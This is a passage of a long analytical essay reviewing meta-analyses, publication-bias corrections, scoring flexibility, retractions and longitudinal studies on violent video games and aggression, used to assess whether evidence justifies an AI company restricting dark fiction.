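Patti Valkenburg argued in *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015) that Ferguson's choice of controlled estimates was unjustified on methodological and theoretical grounds. One general difficulty is that studies control for different things. An estimate that holds only sex fixed measures something different from one that also holds family conflict and personality fixed, and it isn't obvious what their average means. Controlling for personality can also remove part of a real effect.

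Ferguson (2015) replied in *Pay No Attention to That Data Behind the Curtain* that researchers should judge each case separately, and that the controlled estimates had not distorted his results. In a newsletter article for media psychologists, he added that raw correlations tend to be spuriously high. This is a good objection to those from surveys, but it has less force against randomised experiments.

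Luis Furuya-Kanamori and Suhail Doi then reanalysed Ferguson's data in *Angry Birds, Angry Children, and Angry Meta-Analysts*. They argued that pooling partial correlations is legitimate if the factors held fixed are similar enough. Using standardised outcomes and a different statistical model, they estimated the effect of violent games on aggressive behaviour at 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.091. The interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant, whereas Valkenburg had described Ferguson's effects as non-significant. Yet Furuya-Kanamori and Doi thought their result confirmed Ferguson's, because the effect was still very small.

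They also estimated the effect of video games in general at 0.062, with an interval of 0.012 to 0.112. If violence were the harmful ingredient, one would expect violent games to have a clearly larger effect than games as a whole. The estimates don't show this, which is awkward for a company that wants to restrict violent content in particular. Violence could still matter, since the interval for games in general is wide and many popular games are violent.

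Patrick Markey agreed with Ferguson on the main result. In *Finding the Middle Ground in Violent Video Game Research* (2015), he concluded that violent games have almost no effect on children's aggression and that other variables often explain the links in earlier studies. But he also urged researchers to accept results that contradict their theories and to take less extreme positions.

Valkenburg wanted the debate to shift to which children are susceptible. An average can hide large differences between children. If one child in ten became more aggressive by half a standard deviation and the other nine did not change, the average change would be 0.05 standard deviations. The pooled figures alone cannot show whether such a susceptible group exists. If it does, a company might have a reason to protect those children, but not to refuse dark fiction to everyone, and it would need a way to tell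 who was susceptible.

### Counting effects instead of testing the average

Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard thought the two sides disagreed less than they supposed. In *Finding common ground in meta-analysis "wars" on violent video games* (2019), they re-examined Anderson's and Ferguson's meta-analyses and a third, of longitudinal studies, by Anna Prescott and colleagues. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*, they blamed part of the conflict on researchers' focus on statistical significance. A pooled estimate of 0.05 can be significant in one analysis and non-significant in another only because the second is less precise.

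Mathur and VanderWeele instead asked how many of the true effects were larger than various thresholds. A study's true effect is the result it would have obtained with an unlimited number of participants, so that chance played no part. True effects can differ from study to study because the games, the players and the measures of aggression differ. If they follow a bell curve, the calculation has three steps:

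1. Estimate the average true effect, μ, and the standard deviation of the true effects, τ. The second figure leaves out the variation that chance alone would produce.
2. Choose a threshold, q, such as 0, 0.10 or 0.20.
3. Calculate the share of true effects above it, which is 1 − Φ((q − μ) ÷ τ). Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets.

In one version, Mathur and VanderWeele corrected Anderson's data for publication bias. The average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.14, and they estimated that 100% of the true effects were above 0, 76% above 0.10 and 10% above 0.20. A bell curve with an average of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.05 comes close to reproducing these figures. For example, 0.10 is 0.8 standard deviations below the average, so about 79% of the curve lies above it, compared with their estimate of 76%.

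They also ran a stricter version of each analysis, limited to longitudinal studies and studies that accounted for how aggressive people already were. The table below uses their pooled estimates. They estimated the spread separately for each analysis, but the shares in the table assume a spread of 0.05 throughout, to show how much the average alone affects them.

| Analysis | Pooled estimate | Above 0, if spread is 0.05 | Above 0.10 | Above 0.20 |
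|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, main | 0.17 | over 99% | 92% | 27% |
| Anderson, controlled | 0.08 | 95% | 34% | 1% |
| Ferguson, main | 0.05 | 84% | 16% | under 1% |
| Ferguson, controlled | 0.04 | 79% | 12% | under 1% |
| Prescott, main | 0.10 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

In the table, Anderson's estimate falls sharply from the main analyses to the controlled ones. The gap between Anderson and Ferguson narrows from 0.12 to 0.04, so much of their disagreement seems to be about which studies and controls to use. However, the controlled analyses leave out most of the short laboratory experiments and rely more on studies of people's ordinary behaviour, which are weaker evidence about cause.

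Mathur and VanderWeele concluded that the meta-analyses show "considerable consensus in favor of consistent, but small, detrimental effects". "Small" is well supported. Only Anderson's main analysis has an average near 0.20, and even there most of the true effects would fall below it. "Consistent" is more doubtful for Ferguson's data, because the average is so close to zero that the share of effects above zero depends heavily on how spread out the true effects are. If the spread were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the share above zero in Ferguson's main analysis would fall from 84% to 69%, while the share above 0.20 would rise to about 7%. Violent games would then be harmless in nearly a third of settings and do more harm in a few.

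A figure such as 100% above zero does not mean that every study found more aggression among people who played violent games. Some studies in Anderson's collection found slightly less, which chance can produce even when the true effect is positive. The figure also does not mean that every player becomes more aggressive, since each study's effect is an average over its participants.

### Whether effects this small matter

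The Association for Psychological Science notes that researchers have not agreed on how large an effect must be to matter in the real world. Ferguson told Scientific American that an effect of 0.08, the figure from Prescott's analysis after controls, was essentially meaningless. An effect of that size corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in aggression among young people. Johannes Breuer, another psychologist, agreed and cited a rule of thumb that effects below 0.1 are trivial.

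A rule of thumb can't settle the matter, though, because small changes in an average can have larger effects at the extremes. Suppose aggression follows a bell curve and everyone in a population becomes more aggressive by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.05 when comparing two groups of equal size. The share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about 6,000 more people per million.

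This is the best case for taking small effects seriously, but it depends on generous assumptions. Everyone has to shift by the same amount, including the people who were already the most aggressive. The scale also has to measure something that matters at its upper end. It would be a disaster if 6,000 more people would seriously injure someone, but not necessarily if they would only choose the loudest noise in a laboratory. The argument also concerns a large difference in exposure across a whole population, while a model that refuses one torture scene changes one reader's exposure very slightly.

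### Agreement on an artefact

Aaron Drummond and James Sauer did not accept this reconciliation. In *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence that violent video game content*, they argued that Mathur and VanderWeele had wrongly assumed that the meta-analyses were equally rigorous, and so deserved equal trust, and that even tiny effects are real. They thought Anderson's analysis overstated the evidence, and noted that when Joseph Hilgard and colleagues corrected it for bias, the effects became tiny and closely matched Ferguson's.

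The worry about tiny effects is serious because a flaw shared by many studies can look like a consistent effect. Suppose the true average in Ferguson's main analysis is zero, but parents' disapproval of games, unmeasured family problems and similar biases add 0.05 to the typical result. With a spread of 0.05, Mathur and VanderWeele's calculation would put 84% of effects above zero, when the correct figure would be 50%. This objection is weaker for larger effects, since a bias of 0.05 could not fully explain an average of 0.17.

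Drummond and Sauer also compared the effects of violent games with those in studies of extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to learn things without the known senses. Pooled ESP studies have produced statistically significant effects too, although Drummond and Sauer regard those effects as nonsense. They concluded that we should dismiss the effects of violent games as so small that they are practically meaningless.

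If ESP does not exist, the comparison gives us good reason to doubt that small effects of games are real, because it shows that ordinary research methods can produce small positive results when there is no effect. But it does not show that a real effect of that size would be unimportant. Even a tiny ability to foresee the future would be a very important discovery. An influence of games on behaviour is also much more plausible beforehand than an ability to foresee the future, so the same weak evidence should persuade us more in the case of games.

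Mathur and VanderWeele argue that the meta-analyses look more similar when one takes their results at face value and compares whole distributions of effects. They say that their analyses leave the field's methodological disputes unresolved, including the worry about flawed studies. The comparison is a useful correction for anyone who thinks that Anderson found a large effect and Ferguson found none. It is much less useful to a company deciding whether to believe premise 1, because similar results could come from a common cause in the players or from a common mistake by researchers.

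### The task force and its critics

The American Psychological Association also commissioned a review of the evidence, and its task force published a technical report with a meta-analysis in 2015. At the same time, the association issued a policy resolution that linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime. Ferguson welcomed the report's position on violent crime and noted that his own meta-analysis agreed with it.

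Ferguson disliked almost everything else about the report. The task force included only 18 studies, some of them of college students, while his own analysis included 101. He wrote that its voting procedure excluded many studies with null results for unclear reasons. In 2013, before the report appeared, 238 scholars wrote to the association with concerns about the task force. Critics accused some of its members of having conflicts of interest.

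Eighteen careful studies can be more informative than 101 careless ones, but the task force had to choose its 18 by rules that others could check and apply. Ferguson is hardly a neutral judge of a rival analysis, but other researchers can test his complaint about the excluded studies by trying to repeat the selection. That complaint therefore deserves more attention than the complaints about motives.

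Ferguson, Allen Copenhaver and Markey had difficulty reproducing the task force's meta-analysis in *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* (2020). Some of the studies in it did not seem to contain relevant data, and many other available studies were missing. In their own version, violent games had negligible links with aggressive and prosocial behaviour, small links with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and stronger links with desensitisation. They thought poor methods and researchers' expectations had inflated the effects, especially in experiments, and called for a more cautious reading of the evidence than the association had given.

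Ferguson and Markey had both taken a side by then, so this is not an independent check. Still, the pattern of larger effects on aggressive thoughts than on behaviour fits the General Aggression Model fairly well, since most people who have an aggressive thought presumably do not act on it. The same pattern is common in related research. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, a 2022 systematic review, reports that effects on cognitive outcomes are almost always larger than effects on behaviour.

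The distinction matters for the argument about dark fiction because premise 1 is about aggressive acts. A reader who finishes the torture scene with violent images in mind, or who finds the next such scene less shocking, has been affected by it but may not act more aggressively. A company could still restrict fiction because it considers callousness bad in itself, but it would then be relying on a view about what people should feel rather than on evidence that readers mistreat others.

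### More recent work

Research since 2020 has not ended the dispute. The 2022 review describes the effects of violent television and films as modest and puts the pooled correlation for television violence at around 0.21, which is larger than any of the pooled estimates in Mathur and VanderWeele's comparison. The causal effect may not be larger, since Anderson's estimate for games fell by more than half in the stricter analysis and the television figure might too. Barlett and Kjærvik (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the relationships between violent song lyrics and aggressive behavior*, extended the method to music but did not change the estimates for games.

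Much of the recent argument is about how to analyse individual datasets. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) returns to a 2019 study by Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein, who found no link between violent games and aggression. It attributes that result to poor measures and to controlling for too much. With a different measure of violent gaming and different controls, it finds a link in the same data. Ferguson and Valkenburg's 2015 dispute over controls therefore continues, and a researcher's view of it can determine whether a study counts for or against premise 1.

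A dispute over a study of Czech adolescents shows that conclusions can depend on how researchers score exposure to violent games. Each participant had named up to three games, and David Lacko, Hana Machackova and David Smahel used the score of the most violent one. Zhaojun Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data with an average that took account of playing time, and argued that the original conclusions were unwarranted. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) replied in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* that every method has drawbacks. If scores are added up, and higher scores mean more violence, a child who plays three mild games with scores of 1, 2 and 2 ranks above a child who plays one violent game with a score of 4. An average has the opposite problem, because adding a harmless game to two very violent ones lowers the score.

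Lacko and colleagues tried several methods and found that some individual results changed, but no method consistently supported the General Aggression Model. They also reported errors in the exposure scores Teng and Bushman had used. For example, one participant's three games scored 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but the reanalysis listed 4.

Lacko and colleagues' most telling complaint is that Teng and Bushman dismissed some results as small when they pointed towards catharsis, but treated even smaller ones as meaningful when they supported the General Aggression Model. The model doesn't specify how large an effect must be to count as practically important. Unless researchers set a minimum before seeing the results, they can agree that an effect is 0.05 and still disagree about whether it supports the model.

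## Publication bias, failed replications and retracted studies

The best evidence that violent games cause aggression, rather than merely appeal to aggressive people, comes from short randomised laboratory experiments. Premise 1 therefore depends heavily on whether the published experiments are a fair sample of all those that researchers have run. Both sides now accept that the sample is not entirely fair, but they still disagree about how much of the effect remains after correcting for the bias.

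### How missing studies leave a trace

Nobody can count the studies that were never published, but their absence distorts the published evidence. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero if there were no real effect. A study of 52 people needs an observed correlation of about 0.27 to pass this test, while a study of 403 people needs only about 0.10. If the true correlation is 0.05 and journals publish only significant positive results, every published study of 52 people will show a correlation of at least about 0.27, and every one of 403 people at least about 0.10. All of these studies will overestimate the true correlation, usually by more in the smaller studies.

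A funnel plot can reveal publication bias. It shows each study as a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical. Large studies cluster at the top and small ones scatter widely below, so a complete set looks like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with null results are missing, the bottom of the funnel has a gap on the side nearest zero.

Analysts have several ways to correct the average effect for publication bias. Trim-and-fill adds imaginary mirror images of the most extreme studies until the funnel plot is symmetrical. Meta-regression fits a line relating the studies' effect sizes to their standard errors, then extends it to a standard error of zero, where there would be no chance error. For example, if studies with a standard error of 0.15 have an average effect of 0.25 and studies with a standard error of 0.05 have an average effect of 0.11, a straight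 line reaches 0.04 at zero. This method can overcorrect, because small studies sometimes find larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as closer supervision of the participants.

The p-curve uses only significant results, so missing null results don't affect it. If there is no real effect, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so a fifth of them fall between 0.04 and 0.05. If there is a real effect and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, about 74% of the significant p-values fall below 0.01 and only about 3% between 0.04 and 0.05. The analyst estimates the effect size that would best reproduce the published p-values. A cluster just below 0.05 suggests that the effect is absent or very small, or that researchers kept adjusting their analyses until they passed the threshold.

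### The short-term effect after correction

Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder applied these methods to the data behind Anderson's 2010 meta-analysis, which had reported little sign of publication bias. *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior* (2017) concentrated on experiments. Anderson's team had estimated the short-term effect on aggressive behaviour at 0.21. Hilgard's team estimated it at between 0.02 and 0.15.

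They found that effects shrank as studies got larger, and that an unusual number of p-values fell between 0.01 and 0.05. The experiments that Anderson's team had rated as following best practices showed stronger signs of bias than the rest. Nearly all the null results fell outside this group, which made its funnel plot very lopsided. Anderson's team had taken the larger effects in these experiments as a sign that better methods reveal the effect more clearly, but selection could explain them equally well. Such selection needn't involve bad faith, since a conscientious judge who knows the results may still find more faults in a study that found no effect.

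The size of the effect determines how many people an experiment needs. Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With a one-sided test, the number of participants is roughly:

n ≈ (2.49 ÷ z)² + 3

Here z is a transformed version of the correlation, ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], which is almost equal to *r* when *r* is small. If *r* is 0.21, z is 0.213 and the experiment needs about 140 people. If *r* is 0.08, which was the p-curve estimate, it needs about 960. The same formula gives the other figures in the last column:

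| Estimate of the short-term effect | *r* | Variation shared | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.21 | 4.4% | about 140 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.18 | 3.2% | about 190 |
| Upper end of the reanalysis | 0.15 | 2.3% | about 270 |
| p-curve | 0.08 | 0.6% | about 960 |
| Lower end of the reanalysis | 0.02 | 0.04% | over 15,000 |

Four out of five of the best-practice experiments had fewer than 140 participants. If the p-curve estimate is right, even an experiment with 140 would detect the effect only about a quarter of the time. *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments* (Hilgard, 2016), an earlier conference abstract, concluded that no single experiment could be expected to find the effect. It also reported signs of bias in experiments on aggressive feelings.

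Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder accepted that people who play violent games are more aggressive on average. They did not challenge the longitudinal results, because there were too few studies to estimate the bias. Hilgard also considered hundreds of hours of play more likely to affect someone than a single 15-minute session.

Kepes, Bushman and Anderson replied in the same journal with *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*. They conceded that selective publication had harmed knowledge of the subject but thought it had inflated the effects only modestly. They removed outlying studies, used a version of trim-and-fill and averaged the five most precise studies. They also used a selection model, in which the analyst assumes that null results are less likely to be published and gives the published ones extra weight. If a null result is one-fifth as likely to be published as a significant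 one, for instance, each published null result counts as five.

Hilgard objected that trim-and-fill is known to correct too little and that even the five most precise studies may be a biased selection. He was less sure about the selection model, but worried that it assumed publication probabilities instead of estimating them from the data. Mathur and VanderWeele's correction does estimate them, and it lowered Anderson's overall average only slightly. But it covers surveys as well as experiments, so it does not settle the argument about short-term effects.

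The two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio* (Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) gives the defenders' adjusted estimate as a difference of about 0.30 standard deviations. This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.15, which is the critics' upper limit. Settling which side is right requires new experiments that avoid the bias, because every correction method has to make an assumption about studies that nobody has seen.

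### Many ways to score a noise blast

Publication bias does more damage when researchers can get a significant result from almost any dataset, and the noise-blast test gives them many chances to do so. *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) reports at least 13 published ways to turn the volume and duration settings that participants choose into a score. Some researchers use only the first round. Others average the volume over all rounds, multiply the volume by the duration or by its square root or logarithm, or count how often a participant chose a very loud blast.

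Researchers sometimes changed their method from one article to the next without explaining why. In a 2000 study, Anderson and Karen Dill calculated four scores, separating volume from duration and rounds after a win from rounds after a loss. Three showed no significant difference, but Anderson and Dill still wrote of a "convergence of findings".

Elson and colleagues applied the different scores to three of their own experiments. In one, 84 people played the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 3*. Half fired grenades at opponents who died gorily, and the other half fired tennis balls from a toy gun. Some of the results were:

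| Score | Apparent effect of the violent version | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loud settings (8 to 10) | More aggression | below 0.001 |
| Number of quiet settings (1 to 3) | Less aggression | 0.002 |
| Average volume | None | 0.074 |
| Average of volume × duration | None | 0.099 |
| Average duration | None | 0.334 |
| Volume in the first round | None | 0.779 |

A researcher could therefore have reported from the same data that violent games increase aggression, reduce it or have no effect. In the original study, Elson and colleagues scored aggression as the average of volume times duration and found no effect. Players of the violent version chose both very loud and very quiet blasts more often, and the two cancelled out in the average. The violence might have made people more erratic, but a pattern found after trying a dozen scores needs a new experiment to confirm it.

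Suppose there is no effect and a researcher tests 13 independent scores. Each test has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, so the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The real scores overlap a good deal, since people who choose loud blasts also tend to choose long ones, so the true figure is lower, though still well above 5%. If the researcher reports only the significant score and a journal prints it, readers will not know about the other twelve.

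Elson and colleagues also checked how much participants were reacting to their opponent. In the largest of the three experiments, the settings a participant had just received accounted for 39% of the variation in the volume they chose next. Two laboratories that program the fictitious opponent differently may therefore measure different amounts of "aggression" in similar people.

*Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* cites a later review that found over 150 scoring methods, far more than the earlier count of 13. According to the paper's title, though, links with personality vary only "slightly" between methods. That is somewhat reassuring when the test is used to measure stable differences between people, but much less so when it is used to study media effects, where the expected difference is so small that a slight change can determine whether it is statistically significant.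 Defenders of the test reply that its flexibility lets researchers ask different questions, and that there is little evidence of misuse.

*Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues) proposes a standard scoring method. *A Morally Driven Case for Increasing Methodological Rigor in Aggression Science* (Hyatt) argues that varied measures have some value but urges researchers to preregister their predictions and share their data. Preregistration would solve most of the problem even without a standard scoring method.

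### Games that differ in more than violence

An experiment can avoid all these problems and still reveal little about the effect of violence. Researchers have mostly used commercial games, and a shooting game may be faster, harder or more competitive than a puzzle game as well as more violent. Adachi and Willoughby's hot-sauce experiments suggested that competition caused the extra aggression, and other researchers have attributed it to the pace of the action or frustration with clumsy controls. Correcting for publication bias cannot remove such a confound, because unpublished studies would have it too.

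Researchers usually try to rule out these differences with a pilot test, in which a few people rate the games on qualities such as excitement and difficulty. If the ratings don't differ significantly, the researchers treat the games as matched. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues point out in *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?* that a typical pilot has about 20 people, or 12 to 15 for each game. A pilot that small can reliably detect only enormous differences, of about one standard deviation, so a violent game could be substantially more frustrating than the game it's compared with and the two would still be treated as matched.

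The same reasoning applies to critics who run a small experiment, find nothing and conclude that violent games are harmless. Hilgard and colleagues recommend the Bayes factor, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Suppose an experiment finds a difference of only 0.1 standard deviations, and the two hypotheses are no effect and the 0.43 standard deviations implied by Anderson's estimate. With 40 participants, the result is 1.6 times as probable if there is no effect, which is very weak evidence. With 200 participants, it is 12 times as probable. When Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed published null results this way, some strongly supported the absence of an effect, some supported it weakly, and some pointed to a difference between the games.

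A better solution to the matching problem is to alter a single game. In another of the experiments that Elson and colleagues rescored, 214 students played versions of the fantasy game *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*. Some had to complete a quest by fighting and others by sneaking past their enemies. None of the 13 scores differed significantly between the violent and non-violent versions, though the lowest p-value was 0.07. This was the largest of the three experiments and its scores agreed best, as one would expect if many of the striking results in small studies are due to chance.

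### Experiments designed to avoid these problems

The 2019 experiment by Hilgard and colleagues is the most carefully controlled of these studies. They preregistered their hypotheses, design and sample size, but not their analysis plan. They recruited 446 male students at an American university. Each student wrote a short essay about abortion, supposedly for another participant to judge, and then played one of four versions of the shooting game *Doom II* for 15 minutes.

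In the violent versions, players killed aliens that burst into fountains of gore. In the less violent ones, they used a device like a remote control to send lost, silly-looking aliens home. The controls and the enemies' behaviour were the same in both. Each version came in a hard form, in which the aliens fought back, and an easy form, in which they did not. On a seven-point scale, players rated the violence of the violent versions at 5.3 on average and that of the less violent ones at 2.2.

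Afterwards, each student received harsh feedback on his essay, including the comment "This is the stupidest thing I've ever read." He then chose how long the supposed critic would have to hold a fist in painfully cold water, from 0 to 80 seconds in steps of ten. Unlike noise blasts, this choice can be scored in only one way. It also seems to have measured hostility, because students more annoyed by the feedback chose longer times (correlation of 0.33).

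The average choice in all four groups was between about 45 and 53 seconds. Violence raised it by 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.35) and difficulty raised it by 0.10, but neither effect was significant. So the experiment gives no support to the idea that violence matters, and it does not show that difficulty is the cause instead.

The experiment is strong evidence against premise 1 if the premise refers to the effect that the field used to report, but weak evidence against it if the premise refers to the smaller effect that its defenders now propose. The result was 14 times as probable under no effect as under Anderson's original estimate, which lies outside the confidence interval. It was only twice as probable under no effect as under the defenders' reduced estimate of 0.30. The experiment was too small to provide much evidence about an effect as small as the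 p-curve estimate, which would take more than three times as many participants to test.

Hilgard and colleagues give several reasons they might have missed an effect. The alien-rescue game may itself have been violent enough to increase aggression. Nearly a third of the students (29%) chose the full 80 seconds, so the scale could not record any greater aggression from them. The researchers also excluded 114 students who had worked out what the study was about. Excluding them would have upset the random assignment if the gory game had given the purpose away more often, but the remaining groups were almost equal in size (136 and 139).

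For rules on fiction, the first of these weaknesses is partly an advantage. A model that softens the novelist's torture scene writes a milder version of the same events rather than something unrelated, like a puzzle. The researchers made a similar change when they replaced gore with lost aliens, so their experiment comes closer than most to testing a limit on graphic detail. It found no clear benefit from the milder version.

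Randy McCarthy and four colleagues also found no effect in another preregistered experiment, *Does playing video games with violent content temporarily increase aggressive inclinations?* (2016), which the libertarian magazine Reason (2016) reported at the time. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* cites this experiment and replies that some studies are bound to miss an effect that is not large. This is correct, but it raises a problem for the older literature. If the effect is so small that good experiments often miss it, then dozens of much smaller experiments should have missed it even more often, and most of those failures should be in print.

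### Participants who guess the purpose

The defenders have a better argument, which is that participants who guess a study's purpose hide their aggression. Anderson and Bushman had long held this, and there is now direct evidence for it. In the first of two preregistered experiments in *The Game Within the Game* (2024), Seetahul and Greitemeyer asked 788 people online how often they played action and adventure games. They told half that the aim was to confirm that players of violent games are more aggressive, and the other half that the aim was to confirm that they are not. Everyone then played a version of the noise-blast test with riddles.

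People who played more of these games chose longer blasts if they thought the researchers expected no link (β = 0.18), but there was practically no relation among people who thought the researchers expected one (β = −0.004). The difference came from the heavy players, who presumably did not want to confirm an unflattering stereotype. A second experiment with 1,182 people used an aggression questionnaire and added a group who heard nothing about the aim. Heavy players who thought the researchers expected a link again seemed less aggressive than heavy players in the other two groups, which suggests that they were holding back and that the others were not exaggerating.

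So some null results may be underestimates. Seetahul and Greitemeyer studied only the link between people's existing habits and their aggression, and did not assign anyone to play a violent game. In a randomised experiment, heavy players end up in both groups, so their caution would lower measured aggression in both. This caution would hide a real effect of the violent game only if the people who played it held back more, or if everyone became so cautious that no difference could appear. That possibility is a good reason to use convincing cover stories, but it does not show that a short-term effect exists.

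### Retracted studies

Journals have retracted a few studies. The best known is "Boom, Headshot!", by Jodi Whitaker and Brad Bushman, which *Communication Research* first published online in 2012. Students played a violent shooting game, a game with bull's-eye targets or a game without shooting, and then fired a realistic pistol 16 times at a mannequin. Those who had played the violent game with a pistol-shaped controller reportedly hit the head 99% more often than the other students.

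Patrick Markey and Malte Elson noticed irregularities in some of the data behind "Boom, Headshot!", a study by Jodi Whitaker and Brad Bushman of how shooting games affect players' aim. A committee at Ohio State University recommended retraction, and the journal withdrew the article in 2017. Nobody could confirm the disputed values because the original records were unavailable. Bushman later ran a new experiment and reported that games that reward headshots train people to aim for the head.

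Neither the retraction nor the new experiment changes the case for premise 1 much. Hitting a mannequin's head shows skill or habit, and, like Bandura's doll, a mannequin can't want to avoid harm. If the finding is sound, it is about learning to aim with a gun-shaped controller, and someone reading the novelist's torture scene doesn't practise any comparable skill.

The other retractions concern Qian Zhang, a psychologist at Southwest University in China, whose studies reported that violent media made young people more aggressive. Hilgard noticed inconsistent statistics in several of them and wrote to the journals. Readers can often check such figures without the raw data, because the averages, spreads and sizes of two groups determine the result of a simple test of the difference between them. If the reported result is different, at least one of the figures is wrong. Journals retracted some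 of the papers, including *The Priming Effect of Violent Game Play on Aggression Among Adolescents*. By Hilgard's account, the university found that Zhang had a poor grasp of statistics but did not find enough evidence of fraud.

The retracted papers would have mattered most in future meta-analyses. Under the usual weighting, a faulty study of 3,000 people counts about as much as 22 sound studies of 140 people each. But the "headshot" article and the paper on priming appeared after Anderson's 2010 meta-analysis, so withdrawing them does not change its estimate of 0.21. Missing studies and flexible scoring are a much bigger problem for that estimate than the retractions.

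### What is left of the short-term effect

In 2017 Hilgard said he was preparing a Registered Replication Report with Douglas Gentile, a psychologist at Iowa State University who had written a book on violent games with Anderson. Before data collection begins for such a report, a journal commits to publishing the results, even if they are null. A critic and a defender of the research would also have agreed on the method in advance. The study could have settled much of the dispute, but no results seem to have appeared.

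Without such a study, the most defensible estimate is that a short session with a violent game has an effect between zero and a correlation of about 0.15, and the better-controlled evidence favours the lower half of that range. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, go further and say that experiments cannot demonstrate compelling short-term effects. This is a fair description of the evidence, but it doesn't prove that the effect is zero, because no experiment described here was large enough to rule out a very small one.

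If the 0.11 difference is real and the choices follow a bell curve, a random student who played the gory version of *Doom II* would choose a longer time in the cold water than a random student who played the milder version about 53% of the time. That figure would be 50% if there were no effect, and about 62% under Anderson's original estimate. A case for restricting dark fiction because of its effects on people in the following quarter of an hour has to rest on that difference of three percentage points, which was measured among young men who had just been insulted.

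## Whether effects build up over months and years

An effect that is barely detectable after 15 minutes of play could still matter if it grew with repetition. The General Aggression Model predicts that it will grow, because players rehearse aggressive thoughts in each session until those thoughts become habits. Premise 1 could then be true of habitual play even if it is false of a single session. Researchers test this with longitudinal studies, which are only convincing if they account for the possibility that teenagers who are already aggressive choose violent games.

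### Comparing teenagers with each other and with themselves

Teenagers who play more violent games in spring may be more aggressive in autumn only because they were already more aggressive in spring. Suppose that in spring Adam usually plays games with a violence rating of 4 out of 5 and scores about 3 on a five-point aggression questionnaire, while Ben plays games rated 1 and scores about 1.5. Even if neither boy's aggression changes, a researcher who asks only about their games in spring and their aggression in autumn will find that the boy with the more violent games is more aggressive six months later.

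Controlling for earlier aggression means comparing Adam with boys who also scored 3 in spring but play milder games. If Adam has reached 3.3 by autumn and they are still at 3, his games are a plausible cause. This is a big improvement, but a single questionnaire may not reflect his usual level. If Adam has a quiet month in spring and scores 2.5, the researcher will match him with boys whose usual level is 2.5. By autumn Adam is back at 3 and they are still at 2.5, so his games seem to have made him more aggressive when he has only returned to normal.

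The remedy is to compare Adam with himself. If he moves on to games rated 5 and his aggression score then rises above his usual 3, that is a within-person effect. If he stays at 3, there is no such effect, although he is still more aggressive than Ben. The lasting gap between the two boys is a between-person difference, which could come from temperament, family or years of earlier play.

Controlling for earlier aggression can change a result a great deal. For *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, 980 American adults reported twice, six months apart, how often they played violent games and how often they did things like pushing someone or spreading gossip. Playing at the first survey correlated at 0.13 with aggression at the second. But playing also correlated at 0.15 with aggression at the first survey, and aggression at the two surveys correlated at 0.50.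 With earlier aggression held fixed, the coefficient is roughly:

(0.13 − 0.15 × 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.15²) ≈ 0.06

More than half of the link has disappeared. The full analysis also controlled for sex, age and how often the participants' friends played, after which the coefficient for the participants' own play was −0.07 and not significant. Their friends' play did predict their later aggression (β = 0.09), and Tobias Greitemeyer, the psychologist who ran the survey, concluded that aggression spreads from players to the people around them. That may be so, but the participants reported their friends' habits themselves. Those who played a lot tended to say that their friends did too (a correlation of 0.59), so it is hard to separate the two influences.

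### Two meta-analyses of much the same studies

Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression*, pooled 24 longitudinal studies with over 17,000 participants. The average age of participants in each study ranged from 9 to 19, and the gap between surveys ranged from three months to four years. Every estimate controlled for earlier aggression. They used both a fixed-effects model, which assumes that all the studies share one true effect and differ only by chance, and a random-effects model, which lets the true effect vary from study to study and usually gives a wider confidence interval.

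| Model | β, earlier aggression held fixed | β, all available controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | 0.113 (0.098 to 0.128) | 0.080 (0.065 to 0.094) |
| Random effects | 0.106 (0.078 to 0.134) | 0.078 (0.053 to 0.102) |

James Sargent and his colleagues found no evidence of publication bias in these long-term studies, which gives them an advantage over the laboratory experiments. In Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games to Increased Aggression* (2018), Sargent said he hoped the results would "prompt skeptics to reevaluate their position".

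Drummond and colleagues, who are among the sceptics, ran a preregistered meta-analysis of the studies on Prescott's list, plus others that were missing or more recent. It covered 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. Their estimate was 0.059, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.034 to 0.084, and they found no publication bias.

Drummond and colleagues stress that the fall from 0.078 to 0.059 is a 43% cut in the variation explained. This is correct, but the variation explained falls from 0.6% to 0.35%, and the two confidence intervals mostly overlap. The pooled figures are therefore no reason to prefer either team's analysis. Drummond and colleagues also report that some of Prescott's figures were higher than those in the original studies, though they acknowledge that Prescott's team may have obtained special analyses from the original researchers.

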